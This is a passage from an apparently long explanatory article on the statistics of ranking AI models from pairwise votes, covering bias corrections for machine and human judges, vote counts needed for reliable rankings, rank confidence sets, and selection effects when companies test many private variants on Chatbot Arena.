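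The correction compares votes where a model's answer was longer with votes where it was shorter. Suppose A's answer is longer than B's on 80% of questions and wins 60% of those votes, but wins only 50% when it is shorter. A's overall win rate is 58%, a lead of 56 Elo points. If s is A's lead adjusted for length and b is the effect of being the longer answer, A's log-odds of winning are s + b = 0.405 when its answer is longer and s − b = 0 when it is shorter. Both s and b are therefore 0.203, which gives A an adjusted lead of 35 Elo points.

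LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added the number of emojis and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive. Scale AI, a company that supplies training data and evaluations, runs a rival arena called Showdown. According to the *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025), Showdown's ranking also adjusts for loading time, which isn't a feature of the text.

These adjustments assume that the style feature itself wins the extra votes. But a model's longer answers may also contain more substance, and voters may be rewarding that substance. In that case b includes some of the effect of real quality, and the adjustment lowers the scores of wordy models too much. Arena gives a similar warning about its sentiment control, since better answers may also tend to have a more positive tone.

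*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) made this kind of adjustment for a machine judge a few months before Arena did. It fits a regression to the judge's preferences, then predicts what they would have been if both answers had been the same length. This raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98.

### When votes cannot separate quality from bias

The calculation for A and B works only if A's answer is longer on some questions and shorter on others. If A always writes the longer answer, only one equation is left, s + b = 0.405. A lead of 0.405 with no length effect and a lead of zero with a length effect of 0.405 both fit the votes perfectly. In this case s and b are not identifiable, meaning that different values of them predict exactly the same votes.

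Votes against other opponents don't help if every AI model's length is fixed. Suppose three models always write 100, 200 and 300 words, and a plain Bradley–Terry fit gives them scores of 0, 0.3 and 0.6. Now add any amount to the effect of 100 extra words, and subtract the same amount from each model's score for every 100 words it writes. What a model loses in score it regains through length, so no predicted win rate changes. With the first model's score set at zero, here are three of the possible results:

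| Effect of 100 extra words | Score of the 100-word model | Score of the 200-word model | Score of the 300-word model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.4 |

The first row ranks the wordiest model highest, the second rates all three models equally, and the third ranks the wordiest model lowest. All three rows predict the same win rate for every pair, such as 57% for the 200-word model against the 100-word model, so collecting more votes would not help choose between them.

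Votes alone can fail to separate family bias, a judge's tendency to favour or mark down models from its own family, from a real difference in quality. Position bias is easier to separate because a judge can see the same two answers in either order. Liu and colleagues give an example with two AI models from different families and one judge from each family, where every comparison splits 50/50. The two models may be equally good and both judges fair. Or the first model may be better by one unit, while the judge from its family marks it down by one unit and the other judge favours the second model by one unit. The first model's true win rate is 50% in the first case and 73% in the second, but the votes are identical. A judge from a third family would show which case is true, because neither model belongs to its family.

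Arena can estimate b because the length of a model's answers varies from question to question. Someone choosing the best of several finished answers cannot estimate it, because each answer has only one length. In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) analysed this second case. They fixed the length effect at different values and refitted the scores each time. The log-likelihood stayed the same to four decimal places in all 48 sets of machine verdicts they tried, including the largest sets, which had 26 times as many comparisons as the smallest.

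Software still returns a single answer because these fits usually include a prior, a penalty that pulls coefficients towards zero and so selects one of the equally good fits. With the prior that Xu, Zeng and colleagues used, the estimated bias is close to the slope of a straight line through the plain scores plotted against length. The correction therefore assumes that true quality is unrelated to length and removes any part of the scores that rises with length.

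They tested this assumption on sets of 30 factual answers, each assembled from true and false statements. Exactly five answers in each set were fully correct. Some answers also had authoritative-sounding clauses that added no facts, and the researchers assigned these clauses without regard to accuracy. They measured recall, the share of the five best answers that ended up in the top five. They also ran the correction on two existing datasets in which longer answers really did rank higher:

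| Votes | Relation of length to quality | Recall without correction | Recall with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B on the constructed answers | None | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o-mini on the constructed answers | None | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.1 on the constructed answers | None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SummEval, news summaries scored by people | Longer is better | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Nectar, answers ranked by GPT-4 | Longer is better | 0.58 | 0.52 |

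The correction helped cheap judges a great deal when its assumption held, but made results worse when it didn't. In simulations, it stopped helping once the correlation between quality and length exceeded a threshold between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up. Most of the best judges already had perfect recall on the constructed answers, so the correction could not raise it.

Correcting a judge that has no bias also lowers recall. In a simulation, recall fell from 0.86 to 0.79 because the fit had to estimate an effect that did not exist. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, which slightly preferred short answers, recall fell from 0.93 to 0.87.

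With all the votes included, the full model had the same recall (0.85) as a much simpler method, which fits plain scores and then subtracts the straight line through them. Judging each pair in both orders and taking the majority left recall unchanged at 0.61, because this only addresses position bias.

### A test and a design

Xu, Zeng and colleagues suggest comparing the corrected and uncorrected rankings with a few trusted verdicts, from people or a strong judge, and applying the correction only if the corrected ranking agrees with them at least as well. In 6,000 trials with ten trusted verdicts, this rule never allowed a correction where length was a real sign of quality. The trials covered only 60 sets of answers, so the true rate of such errors could still be as high as 6%.

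The rule also often withholds the correction when it would help. Even with 40 trusted verdicts, it approved the correction in only 59% of the sets where length was misleading. Average recall in those sets was 0.76, compared with 0.85 if the evaluator had always applied the correction. The 40 verdicts from a strong judge cost about 14 cents, roughly ten times as much as all the cheap judge's votes on one set.

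Where possible, it is better to change what the judge compares. The researchers wrote each answer twice, once tersely and once with the extra clauses. Because both versions have the same content, their scores cancel, and the judge's choice depends only on b and the position term. With 40 such answers, moving b by up to one unit from its best value lowered the log-likelihood by as much as 172.7. A drop of 1.92 is enough to put a value outside the 95% confidence interval, so these votes measure b well.

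This design only works if the evaluator can rewrite the answers without changing their quality. That is easy for answers built from a stock of statements but much harder for real answers, where an extra clause may make an explanation clearer.

### Judges of different reliability

The extended model lets judges have different biases, but it still assumes that they all respond equally strongly to a difference in quality. Crowd-BT, which Chen, Bennett and colleagues introduced in 2013 for votes from paid crowd workers, drops this assumption. It gives each judge an honesty parameter, h:

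P(judge r picks A) = h_r × P(A beats B) + (1 − h_r) × P(B beats A)

A judge with h = 1 votes as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, one with h = 0.5 flips a coin, and one with h near 0 tends to pick the worse answer. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, argue that this doesn't suit language models, which are rarely hostile but differ in how small a difference they can detect. In Crowd-BT, a judge with h = 0.9 gets at least a tenth of even the most obvious comparisons wrong. Their own model instead multiplies the gap in scores by a discrimination parameter, g:

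log-odds that judge r picks A = g_r × (s_A − s_B)

If A leads by 0.5, a judge with g = 1 picks A 62% of the time, one with g = 3 picks A 82% of the time, and one with g = 0.05 picks A barely more than half the time. The fit estimates each judge's g along with the scores, and it gives more weight to judges with a higher g. Between closely matched competitors, the information in a vote grows with the square of g, so one vote from a judge with g = 2 carries as much information as four from a judge with g = 1.

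If all judges follow the same underlying scores but differ in sharpness, accounting for those differences gives strictly more precise score estimates in large samples than treating the judges alike. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Aggregate-then-Calibrate for Human-Centered Assessment with Theoretical Guarantees*.

The gains over plain Bradley–Terry are mostly small. Xu, Tan and colleagues had ten language models judge early Chatbot Arena conversations involving 20 AI models. The rank correlation with the human ranking was 0.9955 with judge-specific discrimination and 0.9699 without. The correction moved GPT-4 from third place to first, matching the human ranking. But GPT-4 scored 0.728 and Claude-v1 scored 0.725, with intervals of about ±0.21, so the machine votes don't show which was better.

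Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Who can we trust?*, developed a version called BT-sigma, which divides the gap in scores by a number for each judge (the inverse of g). It also uses the probability that a judge gives to each answer, rather than just its choice. They tested it on SummEval with a jury of eight small open models, measuring the rank correlation with human scores (multiplied by 100):

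| Method | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| Plain Bradley–Terry on the jury's choices | 47.34 |
| Crowd-BT | 48.35 |
| Plain Bradley–Terry on the jury's probabilities | 49.40 |
| BT-sigma | 50.50 |
| The best single judge, Gemma-2-9B, on its own probabilities | 50.40 |

The jury with learned weights did barely better than its best member, and the jury with equal weights did worse. BT-sigma is useful in practice because it needs no human scores, and without human scores nobody could have known in advance that Gemma-2-9B was the best judge.

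AGORA, a method for ratings rather than votes, also estimates how well each judge distinguishes good items from bad ones. It uses ratings of one quality, such as coherence, to help estimate another, such as relevance. In *AGORA*, Ahn (2026) reports that the method's correlation with human ratings on SummEval was 0.568, against 0.543 for a simple average. When Ahn converted the ratings into pairwise votes, the correlation was 0.558 for a version of AGORA for votes, 0.557 for Bradley–Terry with a discrimination parameter and 0.543 for plain Bradley–Terry. On a set of translations, the discrimination parameter lowered the correlation from 0.359 to 0.349, so weighting judges can also make the results worse.

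A low discrimination estimate can reflect position bias rather than an inability to tell answers apart. In the data that Xu, Tan and colleagues collected, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B had one of the lowest estimates. Liu and colleagues found that this judge had picked the answer shown first in more than 99% of matched pairs, in which it saw the same two answers in both orders. A statistical model without a position term can only represent such a judge as insensitive to quality.

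Their own model, OSCAR, therefore combines discrimination with position, length and family terms for each judge. They compared versions of it by their prediction loss (lower is better) on votes that they had left out of the fit:

| Dataset | Discrimination only | Discrimination and position | All three biases, equal discrimination | OSCAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 0.615 | 0.529 | 0.537 | 0.522 |
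| MT-Bench | 0.521 | 0.437 | 0.450 | 0.436 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.609 | 0.505 | 0.505 | 0.500 |
| Xu, Tan and colleagues' data | 0.623 | 0.482 | 0.488 | 0.481 |

The position term made by far the largest difference. Many of these judges were older or small models, but newer ones can need the term too. On one set of constructed answers, Xu, Zeng and colleagues estimated a position term of 1.36 for Claude Opus 4.8, which means it would pick the first of two equally good answers 80% of the time. Adding the term also changed which judges ranked as least sensitive. On UltraFeedback, Mixtral-8x7B rose from 19th to 15th of 20, so a rule that drops the three least sensitive judges would no longer drop it.

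In simulations where all three biases were present, OSCAR picked the truly best model in 96 of 100 runs, while a version that corrected only for length did so in 12. But the simulated judges had exactly the biases that OSCAR corrects for, so the test favoured it.

### Judges that share a bias

Discrimination is measured against a ranking that the same judges produced. Xu, Tan and colleagues themselves warn that the parameter does not measure correctness.

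Suppose three judges always pick the longer answer, a fourth always picks the more accurate one, and the longer answer is the more accurate in half of all pairs. Each of the first three agrees with the other two every time and with the fourth half the time, an average of 83%, while the accurate judge's average is only 50%. Weighting judges by agreement therefore gives the accurate judge the least influence. A discrimination model reduces that influence further because it treats length as the underlying score and sets the accurate judge's g close to zero. With equal weights, the accurate judge would at least have put the more accurate of two equally long answers ahead.

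BT-sigma is less exposed to this problem because it rewards judges for being consistent with themselves, so a consistent judge in the minority can gain influence. In Qian and colleagues' tests, the learned weights were strongly correlated with how well judges avoided circular preferences (a rank correlation of 0.95 on SummEval). But a biased judge can also be perfectly consistent, for example by always picking the longer answer. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that, without known correct answers, no method can distinguish a consistent, biased majority from a correct minority. Ahn likewise notes that AGORA inherits any bias that all its judges share.

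One remedy is the model by Yu and colleagues, which includes a common ranking, a sensitivity for each judge, and patterns of disagreement that several judges may share. They simulated six judges who were reliable only in mathematics and three who were reliable only in coding, without labeling the two groups in the model's input. The model recovered the right overall ranking in 48 of 50 runs, compared with 35 for a model with sensitivity alone and none for plain Bradley–Terry.

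Yu and colleagues' model still fails when a large enough bloc of votes is biased. They added a source that always favoured one group of AI models and cast about as many votes as the whole panel. On Chatbot Arena data, the correlation between rankings before and after adding this source was 0.17 for their model, 0.06 for sensitivity alone and 0.03 for plain Bradley–Terry. On another dataset, it was −0.33 for all three.

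### Correcting machine votes with human ones

Human votes can reveal a bias that all the machine judges share. They are expensive, but a small number can correct a large number of machine votes through a method called prediction-powered estimation. The machine judges everything, people judge a random sample of the same kind of items, and the average difference on the shared sample becomes the correction:

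corrected win rate = machine's rate on all items + (human rate − machine's rate on the shared sample)

Suppose a machine judge gives an AI model a 62% win rate on 10,000 items. On another 400 items, the machine gives it 61% and human judges give it 55%. The machine overrates the model by 6 points on these 400 items, so the corrected estimate is 62 − 6 = 56%.

The precision of this estimate depends mainly on how often the machine and the people disagree on single items. Each disagreement adds either plus one or minus one to the sum of differences, and each agreement adds zero. If they disagree on 15% of items, the variance of one difference is 0.15 − 0.06² = 0.146. The standard error is then

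√(0.146/400 + 0.62 × 0.38/10,000) = 2.0 percentage points

The 400 human votes alone would give 55% with a standard error of 2.5 points, so adding the machine votes makes the estimate more precise. If the human and machine votes disagree on 30% of items, the standard error of the corrected estimate rises to 2.8 points, and using only the human votes would be better. With these numbers, the break-even point is about 24% disagreement. The machine judges that Norman and colleagues tested on MT-Bench disagreed with people on 15% to 21% of pairs, excluding ties, so some judges come fairly close to the break-even point.

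A weighted version avoids this loss. It starts from the human rate and adds only a fraction, w, of what the machine contributes:

corrected win rate = human rate + w × (machine's rate on all items − machine's rate on the shared sample)

With w = 1 this is the first formula, and with w = 0 it ignores the machine. The best w depends on how closely the two sets of votes go together, which the shared sample shows:

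| Disagreement | Best w | Estimate | Standard error | Equivalent number of human votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.69 | 55.7% | 1.8 points | About 750 |
| 30% | 0.38 | 55.4% | 2.3 points | About 470 |

With the best weight w, adding the machine votes can't make the estimate less precise than one from the human votes alone, apart from a small error in estimating w. More machine votes would add very little precision. At 15% disagreement, even an unlimited number combined with the 400 human votes would be only about as precise as 780 human votes.

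The same idea works for a whole ranking. A Bradley–Terry fit matches each AI model's predicted wins to its observed wins, so an evaluator can replace the observed wins with corrected ones. Each model needs its own correction, because a machine judge may overrate one model and underrate another. Giving each of 20 models 400 shared votes would take 4,000 human votes, since each vote involves two models. The shared items must also be a fair sample, because a correction learned on short factual questions may be wrong for essays.

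Xie and colleagues use human comparisons to set the order of the items and a machine's scores to set the distances between them. Where the machine's scores contradict the human order, the method averages the conflicting scores. If people rank three items from worst to best and the machine scores them 5, 7 and 6, the final scores are 5, 6.5 and 6.5.

### Choosing the reference judge

Every correction that uses trusted votes moves the ranking toward the preferences of the people who cast them. The 56% in the example estimates how often people like those in the sample would have preferred the model's answers if they had judged all the items. If those people prefer a confident but false answer, it still counts as a win in the corrected figure.

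The choice of reference can decide whether a correction looks like an improvement. On Nectar, where adjusting for length lowered recall, the reference ranking came from GPT-4, which itself rewards detail. LLMBar tests whether judges can see past superficial appeal. It uses human verdicts, and its creators deliberately made many of the worse answers attractive. In one part of LLMBar, GPT-4o-mini preferred the longer answer in 40% of pairs, while the human reference did so in 13%. Xu, Zeng and colleagues used some of the human verdicts to fit a correction for length and formatting, and GPT-4o-mini's agreement with the human verdicts on the remaining pairs rose from 58% to 86%. In the part where the worse answers were not deliberately made attractive, GPT-4o-mini and the human reference preferred the longer answer about equally often, and the correction changed almost nothing.

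The higher correlation in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* likewise shows closer agreement with Arena's voters, who have their own style preferences. For questions with known answers, an evaluator can use the answer key as the reference, and the same arithmetic then estimates accuracy. Requests for advice and political arguments have no answer key, so their corrected scores still reflect the reference judge's mistakes and tastes.

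## How many votes a ranking needs

More votes reduce random error but don't remove a judge's bias. A confidence interval narrows with the square root of the number of votes, so halving its width takes four times as many. Near the top of a large leaderboard, where AI models differ by only a few Elo points, ranking them reliably takes far more votes than most people would guess.

### One pair of models

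Suppose a researcher compares models A and B by collecting n independent votes that each pick a winner. If the models are equal, A's share of the votes varies around 50% with a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 0.5/√n. The researcher reports a difference if the share is more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%. If the models are equal, the researcher will wrongly report a difference 5% of the time, which is the test's significance level.

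The test should also detect a real difference. Its chance of doing so is its power, and researchers usually aim for 80%. If A truly wins a share p of the votes, 80% power requires p to clear the 1.96 standard errors with another 0.84 to spare:

p − 0.5 = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / √n

Solving for n gives

n = [ (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5) ]²

With a lead of 10 Elo points, p is 0.5144. The numerator is then 1.40 and the denominator 0.0144, so n is about 9,500.

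| True lead in Elo points | A's win rate | Decisive votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50.7% | 38,000 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 9,500 |
| 20 | 52.9% | 2,400 |
| 50 | 57.1% | 380 |
| 100 | 64.0% | 100 |
| 200 | 76.0% | 27 |

These figures exclude ties. If 30% to 40% of votes are ties, as in the Arena data described earlier, getting 9,500 decisive votes requires about 14,000 to 16,000 votes in total. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led Gemini 4 Argon by seven points. Confirming that lead would take about 19,000 decisive votes between those two models.

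A study that is too small will usually miss a real difference, and will overestimate the difference when it does find one. Suppose A leads B by 10 Elo points and the study has 400 votes. The result is significant only if one model wins at least 54.9% of the votes, a lead of 34 points. Any significant lead for A is therefore more than three times the true lead. The study has about a 9% chance of a significant result, and B appears to be the winner in one out of sixteen significant results.

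### Twenty debates

Debates are slow and expensive to run, so debate studies tend to be small. *A superpersuasive autonomous policy debating system* (Roush, Gonier and colleagues, 2025) tested DeepDebater, a program that researches and delivers both sides of an American school policy debate. In 20 rounds against human-written cases, judged by Google's Gemini, DeepDebater won 9 of 10 when opposing the proposed policy and 8 of 10 when defending it, or 85% overall.

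DeepDebater won 17 of 20 debates, which gives a 95% interval of 64% to 95% for its win rate (using Wilson's formula, which suits small samples). On the Elo scale, that is a lead of about 100 to 500 points. The result is good evidence that Gemini prefers DeepDebater to these human-written cases, but 20 debates are too few to show whether the advantage is clear or overwhelming. Narrowing the interval to five percentage points either way would take about 200 debates. DeepDebater's win rates on the two sides, 90% and 80%, differ by only one debate.

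Roush and colleagues also gave the same 20 transcripts to two other judges. DeepDebater won 80% of the debates according to Claude and 83% according to GPT-4.1. Their agreement with Gemini (Cohen's κ) was 0.75 and 0.89, respectively. Some of these numbers can't come from one verdict per debate. Sixteen wins in 20 is 80% and 17 is 85%, so no number of wins gives 83%. If Gemini gave DeepDebater 17 wins and Claude gave it 16, κ would be 0.83 with one disagreement and 0.48 with three, but never 0.75. The researchers may have averaged several runs. Either way, the check shows that the result doesn't depend much on which of these judges reads the transcripts, but the sample is still only 20 debates.

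### What the recovery theorems promise

Fang and colleagues survey proofs that a ranking of n competitors can be recovered from a number of random comparisons that grows roughly as n log n. For the 427 models on Arena's Text board, half of n log n is about 1,300 votes, with each model appearing in about six. That is too few to rank them. A model with v votes against equally strong opponents of known score has a standard error of about 347/√v Elo points, which is 142 points for six votes.

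The n log n figure comes from the requirement that a chain of opponents connect every model to every other. If a site draws fewer random pairs than about half of n log n, some model will probably have no votes. The theorems show that some constant multiple of n log n votes is enough to limit the errors, but they don't give the constant. They are mainly useful for showing how the requirement grows. Doubling a leaderboard from 427 models to 854 multiplies the number of votes needed by about 2.2.

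Some of the theorems bound only the average error, which can be small even if one model's score is far off. Others bound the largest error. If d is the number of opponents each model meets, Han and colleagues show that, with high probability, the error in every gap is at most a constant times

√(log n / d) + (log n)² / d

If every pair of models on the Text board met once, for a total of 90,951 votes, the expression for the error bound would come to 0.21 on the log-odds scale, or 36 Elo points, before multiplying by the unstated constant. The bound guarantees the right order for two models only if their true gap is larger than the bound. The top fifteen models on that board were 2.4 points apart on average, and separating two models that close would take about 160,000 decisive votes between them.

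### Thin and uneven schedules

The electrical comparison from Han and colleagues, with each pair of models as a wire, also gives the width of an interval. A wire's conductance is the number of votes times p(1 − p), where p is the chance that one model beats the other. In large samples, the variance of the estimated gap between two models is the resistance of the whole network between them. Here are five ways to spread votes over three equally good models:

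| Votes on A and B | Votes on B and C | Votes on A and C | 95% interval for A's lead over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2,000 | ±15 points |
| 667 | 667 | 667 | ±22 points |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | ±30 points |
| 1,900 | 100 | 0 | ±70 points |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0 | ±68 points |

Comparing A and C through B takes four times as many votes as comparing them directly, because there are two gaps to measure and each gets only half the votes. In the last row, the 8,100 extra votes between A and B hardly help, because the 100 votes between B and C limit the precision.

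Votes on lopsided matches also carry less information. The information in a vote is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is one model's probability of winning. This is 0.25 for an even match but 0.083 when one model is rated 400 points below the other, about a third as much. If the schedule is very unbalanced, rating errors may not follow the normal distribution that the usual confidence intervals rely on, even when matches connect every model to every other.

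Another difficulty is that many sites use the votes so far to pick the next pair, so the data are not a fixed set of independent draws. Sargent, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback*, derive valid intervals for this case. Their method weights rarely drawn pairs more heavily, as Arena does, but updates the weights with every vote. It also adds machine verdicts corrected with human ones. In their synthetic experiments, the method reduced costs by up to 53% at the same precision. They also prove that the site has to keep drawing some pairs at random unless the machine judge predicts human votes perfectly.

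Unequal weights reduce the effective number of votes. If a site gives 1,000 votes a weight of 1 and 100 votes a weight of 10, those 1,100 votes are worth only about 364 equally weighted votes, by the usual approximation (the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares).

### Votes that are not independent

All the calculations so far assume independent votes. Votes on the same question tend to go the same way because everyone sees the same two answers, and one user's votes tend to reflect the same tastes. If a study has m votes on each item, and r is the correlation between two votes on the same item, then

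effective sample size = total votes / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

This is the number of independent votes that would carry as much information. Suppose 20 people vote on each of 200 questions, for 4,000 votes in all:

| Correlation r | Effective sample size | 95% interval for a win rate near 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | ±1.5 percentage points |
| 0.1 | 1,379 | ±2.6 percentage points |
| 0.3 | 597 | ±4.0 percentage points |
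| 1 | 200 | ±6.9 percentage points |

A win rate of 52% would look significant if the votes were independent, but not with a correlation of just 0.1. Adding votes on the same questions can't raise the effective sample size above the number of questions divided by r, which is 2,000 here, but adding new questions can. The extra judges in the DeepDebater study also add little. If r between judges is about 0.8, by the same formula their 60 verdicts on 20 transcripts are worth about 23 independent ones.

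An arena is less exposed to this problem, since most visitors bring their own questions. By January 2024, Chatbot Arena had 240,000 votes, an average of 2.7 per voter. If everyone had voted equally often and r were 0.1, those votes would carry as much information as about 205,000 independent votes. But some people vote far more than others, so m in the formula should be the average weighted by votes, which a few very active users can make much higher than 2.7.

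The bootstrap can account for these correlations without an estimate of r. A researcher draws questions at random from the original list, with replacement, until there are as many as before, then takes all the votes on each question drawn and refits the scores. After perhaps 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the results for each score is its interval. Drawing single votes instead of whole questions would treat correlated votes as independent and make the interval too narrow. The robust intervals that Chatbot Arena adopted allow for a false Bradley–Terry formula, but they still treat votes as independent unless the calculation groups them by question.

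The choice of what to resample depends on which parts of the data could have been different. Resampling users shows how much the ranking depends on who voted. If both users and questions matter, a researcher can resample both at once. Resampling whole model families shows how much the scores depend on which opponents were included. This matters because leaving out one family moved other models by up to four places in the study by Fleisig and colleagues. With only five or six families, though, a bootstrap over families is very rough, and leaving out one at a time is easier to interpret.

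### From scores to ranks

Two models can differ significantly even when their intervals overlap, so checking for overlap, as readers often do, can miss a real difference. Suppose A scores 1,508 and B scores 1,500, each with an interval of ±5. The intervals overlap between 1,503 and 1,505. But if the two errors are independent, the interval for the gap is ±√(5² + 5²), or about ±7.1, so A's 8-point lead is significant. The overlap check is too strict because it allows for A's score being 5 points too high and B's being 5 points too low at once, which is less likely than either error alone. In a Bradley–Terry fit, the errors are usually somewhat correlated, so the interval for a gap should come from the fit itself.

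That settles a single pair chosen in advance, but a leaderboard invites readers to compare every pair. Twenty models make 190 pairs. If all 20 were equally good and a researcher tested each pair at the 5% level, nine or ten pairs would appear to differ. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of even one false difference below 5%. With 190 tests, a gap must exceed 3.65 standard errors instead of 1.96. Keeping 80% power then multiplies the votes needed by

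((3.65 + 0.84) / (1.96 + 0.84))² ≈ 2.6

Detecting a 10-point gap now takes about 24,000 decisive votes instead of 9,500, or about 2.5 times as many. That multiple grows slowly with the size of the board, and would be about 4.4 for all 90,951 pairs on the Text board.

Arena bases its "rank spread" on overlapping intervals. Besides the best possible rank described earlier, the spread includes a worst rank, which is one plus the number of other models whose upper limits exceed the model's lower limit. If all the intervals are equally wide and the errors are independent, two intervals separate only when the gap between the models' scores exceeds 2.77 standard errors of the difference. Two equal models would separate 0.56% of the time. That is stricter than necessary for one pair but not strict enough for a large board, since 20 equally good models would produce about one false separation on average.

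A confidence set for a rank solves this problem by using the gaps. Mogstad, Romano and colleagues developed the method in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement* (2020), and Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai applied it to AI models in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026). The method constructs intervals for the gaps that are all correct together 95% of the time, then counts how many models are significantly better or worse than a given model. If 2 of 20 models are significantly better and 11 are significantly worse, the confidence set for its rank is 3 to 9.

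A marginal set covers the rank of one model named in advance. It uses only that model's 19 gaps, so the Bonferroni threshold is 3.01 standard errors. A simultaneous set covers all 20 ranks at once and uses all 190 gaps, which raises the threshold to 3.65. The marginal set is enough for deciding whether to keep using one particular model, but picking the best model from the table requires the simultaneous set, because the choice depends on the results.

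The Bonferroni threshold is slightly too high because the 190 gaps share the same 20 scores. A bootstrap can find a better threshold by repeatedly simulating new votes, refitting the scores and recording the largest error in any gap. For 20 equally precise scores, this lowers the threshold from 3.65 to about 3.54. *Differentially Private Statistical Inference for Rankings from Pairwise Comparisons* (Xia and Gu, 2026) develops a bootstrap for constructing rank sets and testing whether a model belongs in the top K. It works even when the fit adds noise to protect voters' privacy.

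A simpler method resembles Arena's rule. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) describes a procedure, published by Gao and colleagues in 2023, that gives the model of interest an ordinary 95% interval and every other model a slightly wider one. The procedure then counts how many of the other intervals lie entirely above that model's interval and how many lie entirely below it.

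Rank sets that fully reflect the uncertainty in the data can be very wide. Mogstad and colleagues ranked American local areas by how well children from poor families do as adults. The sets were small when the ranking covered only the 50 most populous areas but much less informative when it covered every area. Avelar Menendez and colleagues used about 55,000 Arena votes to fit scores that vary with question length. The rank sets of the two models they plotted, GPT-4-1106 and Vicuna-7b, were narrow for short questions but widened for long ones, until the data no longer supported an order among several of the five models compared. In that case, the researchers report a partial order, which ranks only the pairs of models that the votes can separate.

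Specialist boards have the same problem because they have fewer votes. Sargent and colleagues note that in October 2026 the top model on Arena's mathematics board had a rank set from 1 to 29. The rank sets of the top five models contained 27 ranks on average. A company could therefore accurately advertise a model as first on that board even though its true rank might be 29th.

### The best of many variants

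Suppose a company tests ten equally good variants of a model, each with a standard error of 10 points, and releases the one with the highest score. On average, the highest of ten draws from a bell curve is 1.54 standard errors above the mean, so the released variant looks about 15 points better than it is. Each measurement was unbiased, but the company chose the one with the largest upward error, and an ordinary confidence interval doesn't account for that choice.

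The size of the illusion depends on the number of variants and the votes on each. The next table assumes equally good variants and 35% ties, counted as half-wins:

| Variants tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 points | 3 points | 2 points |
| 10 | 14 points | 8 points | 4 points |
| 27 | 18 points | 10 points | 6 points |
| 50 | 20 points | 12 points | 6 points |

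*The Leaderboard Illusion* argued in 2025 that a few large companies could test many private variants of a model on Chatbot Arena and publish only the best result. The researchers, several of them at Cohere, whose models compete on Arena, examined about 2 million votes on 243 models. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants before releasing Llama 4. They recommended that Arena publish every score permanently, limit each company to perhaps three private variants at a time, and disclose which models it removes.

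LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* says that any company could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, under a policy public since March 2024. It also objects that a claimed gain of over 100 points came from a simulation whose spread the critics had chosen arbitrarily. LMArena calculates that selection adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that the effect disappears as new votes arrive.

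LMArena's figure of 11 points is credible, because the table gives almost the same number for 50 variants with 3,000 votes each, and nothing near 100. But that gain exceeds the seven-point lead between the top two models in November 2026, and it is larger if each variant has fewer votes.

The critics had also submitted the same model twice and received scores of 1,069 and 1,054. LMArena pointed out that the intervals, ±27 and roughly ±20, overlap. A 15-point gap is well within chance error, but a company can exploit error of this size by submitting many variants and keeping the best. With intervals of ±27, the highest-scoring of ten equally good variants would score about 21 points too high on average.

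Fresh votes fix this part of the problem, but only gradually if the score still includes the old ones. If 3,000 test votes overstate a model by 11 points, adding 2,000 fresh votes lowers the error to 6.6 points, and adding 27,000 lowers it to 1.1. Counting only votes cast after the choice would remove it immediately. For companies that had tested more than ten variants in parallel, LMArena promised to mark scores as "provisional" until 2,000 fresh votes had arrived. Under Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, scores from anonymous testing are preliminary until enough fresh votes have come in. The policy still allows several variants and requires at least 1,000 votes on each unreleased model.

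Fresh votes remove the part of a variant's lead that came from luck, but not a real advantage with Arena's voters. Suppose the true scores of ten variants differ with a standard deviation of 10 points and the standard error is also 10. The highest score will be about 22 points above average, half from luck and half from a real advantage. LMArena argues that helping companies find their best models is good, which is true for users who share its voters' tastes. But if the winning variant leads because of a style those voters like, its lead will persist in fresh votes from the same crowd.

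Fresh votes don't address unequal access to data either. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. In an experiment, increasing the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70% raised its win rate on the ArenaHard test from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena answered that ArenaHard has 500 fixed questions and a machine judge, so the gain doesn't show what would happen on the live site. LMArena is right that the size of the gain could differ there, but ArenaHard's questions resemble those on Arena, so some of the gain would probably carry over.

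Stopping the count as soon as two models appear to differ is also a problem, because a lucky streak can be mistaken for a real difference. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* set testing of a public model at 3,000 votes, or fewer if its interval was already small enough to distinguish it from its neighbours. If a researcher compares two equal models and checks for significance at ten evenly spaced points, the chance of a false difference rises from 5% to about 19%. Sequential methods avoid this by using wider intervals at each check.

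Extra votes from a new source can also introduce new biases. In May 2026, Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) announced that Arena would count votes from ordinary chats it had turned into comparisons. The extra votes narrowed the intervals, but they favoured the answer on the left and models from the same company as the model used earlier in the chat. Arena had to correct for both biases.

### Removing a few votes

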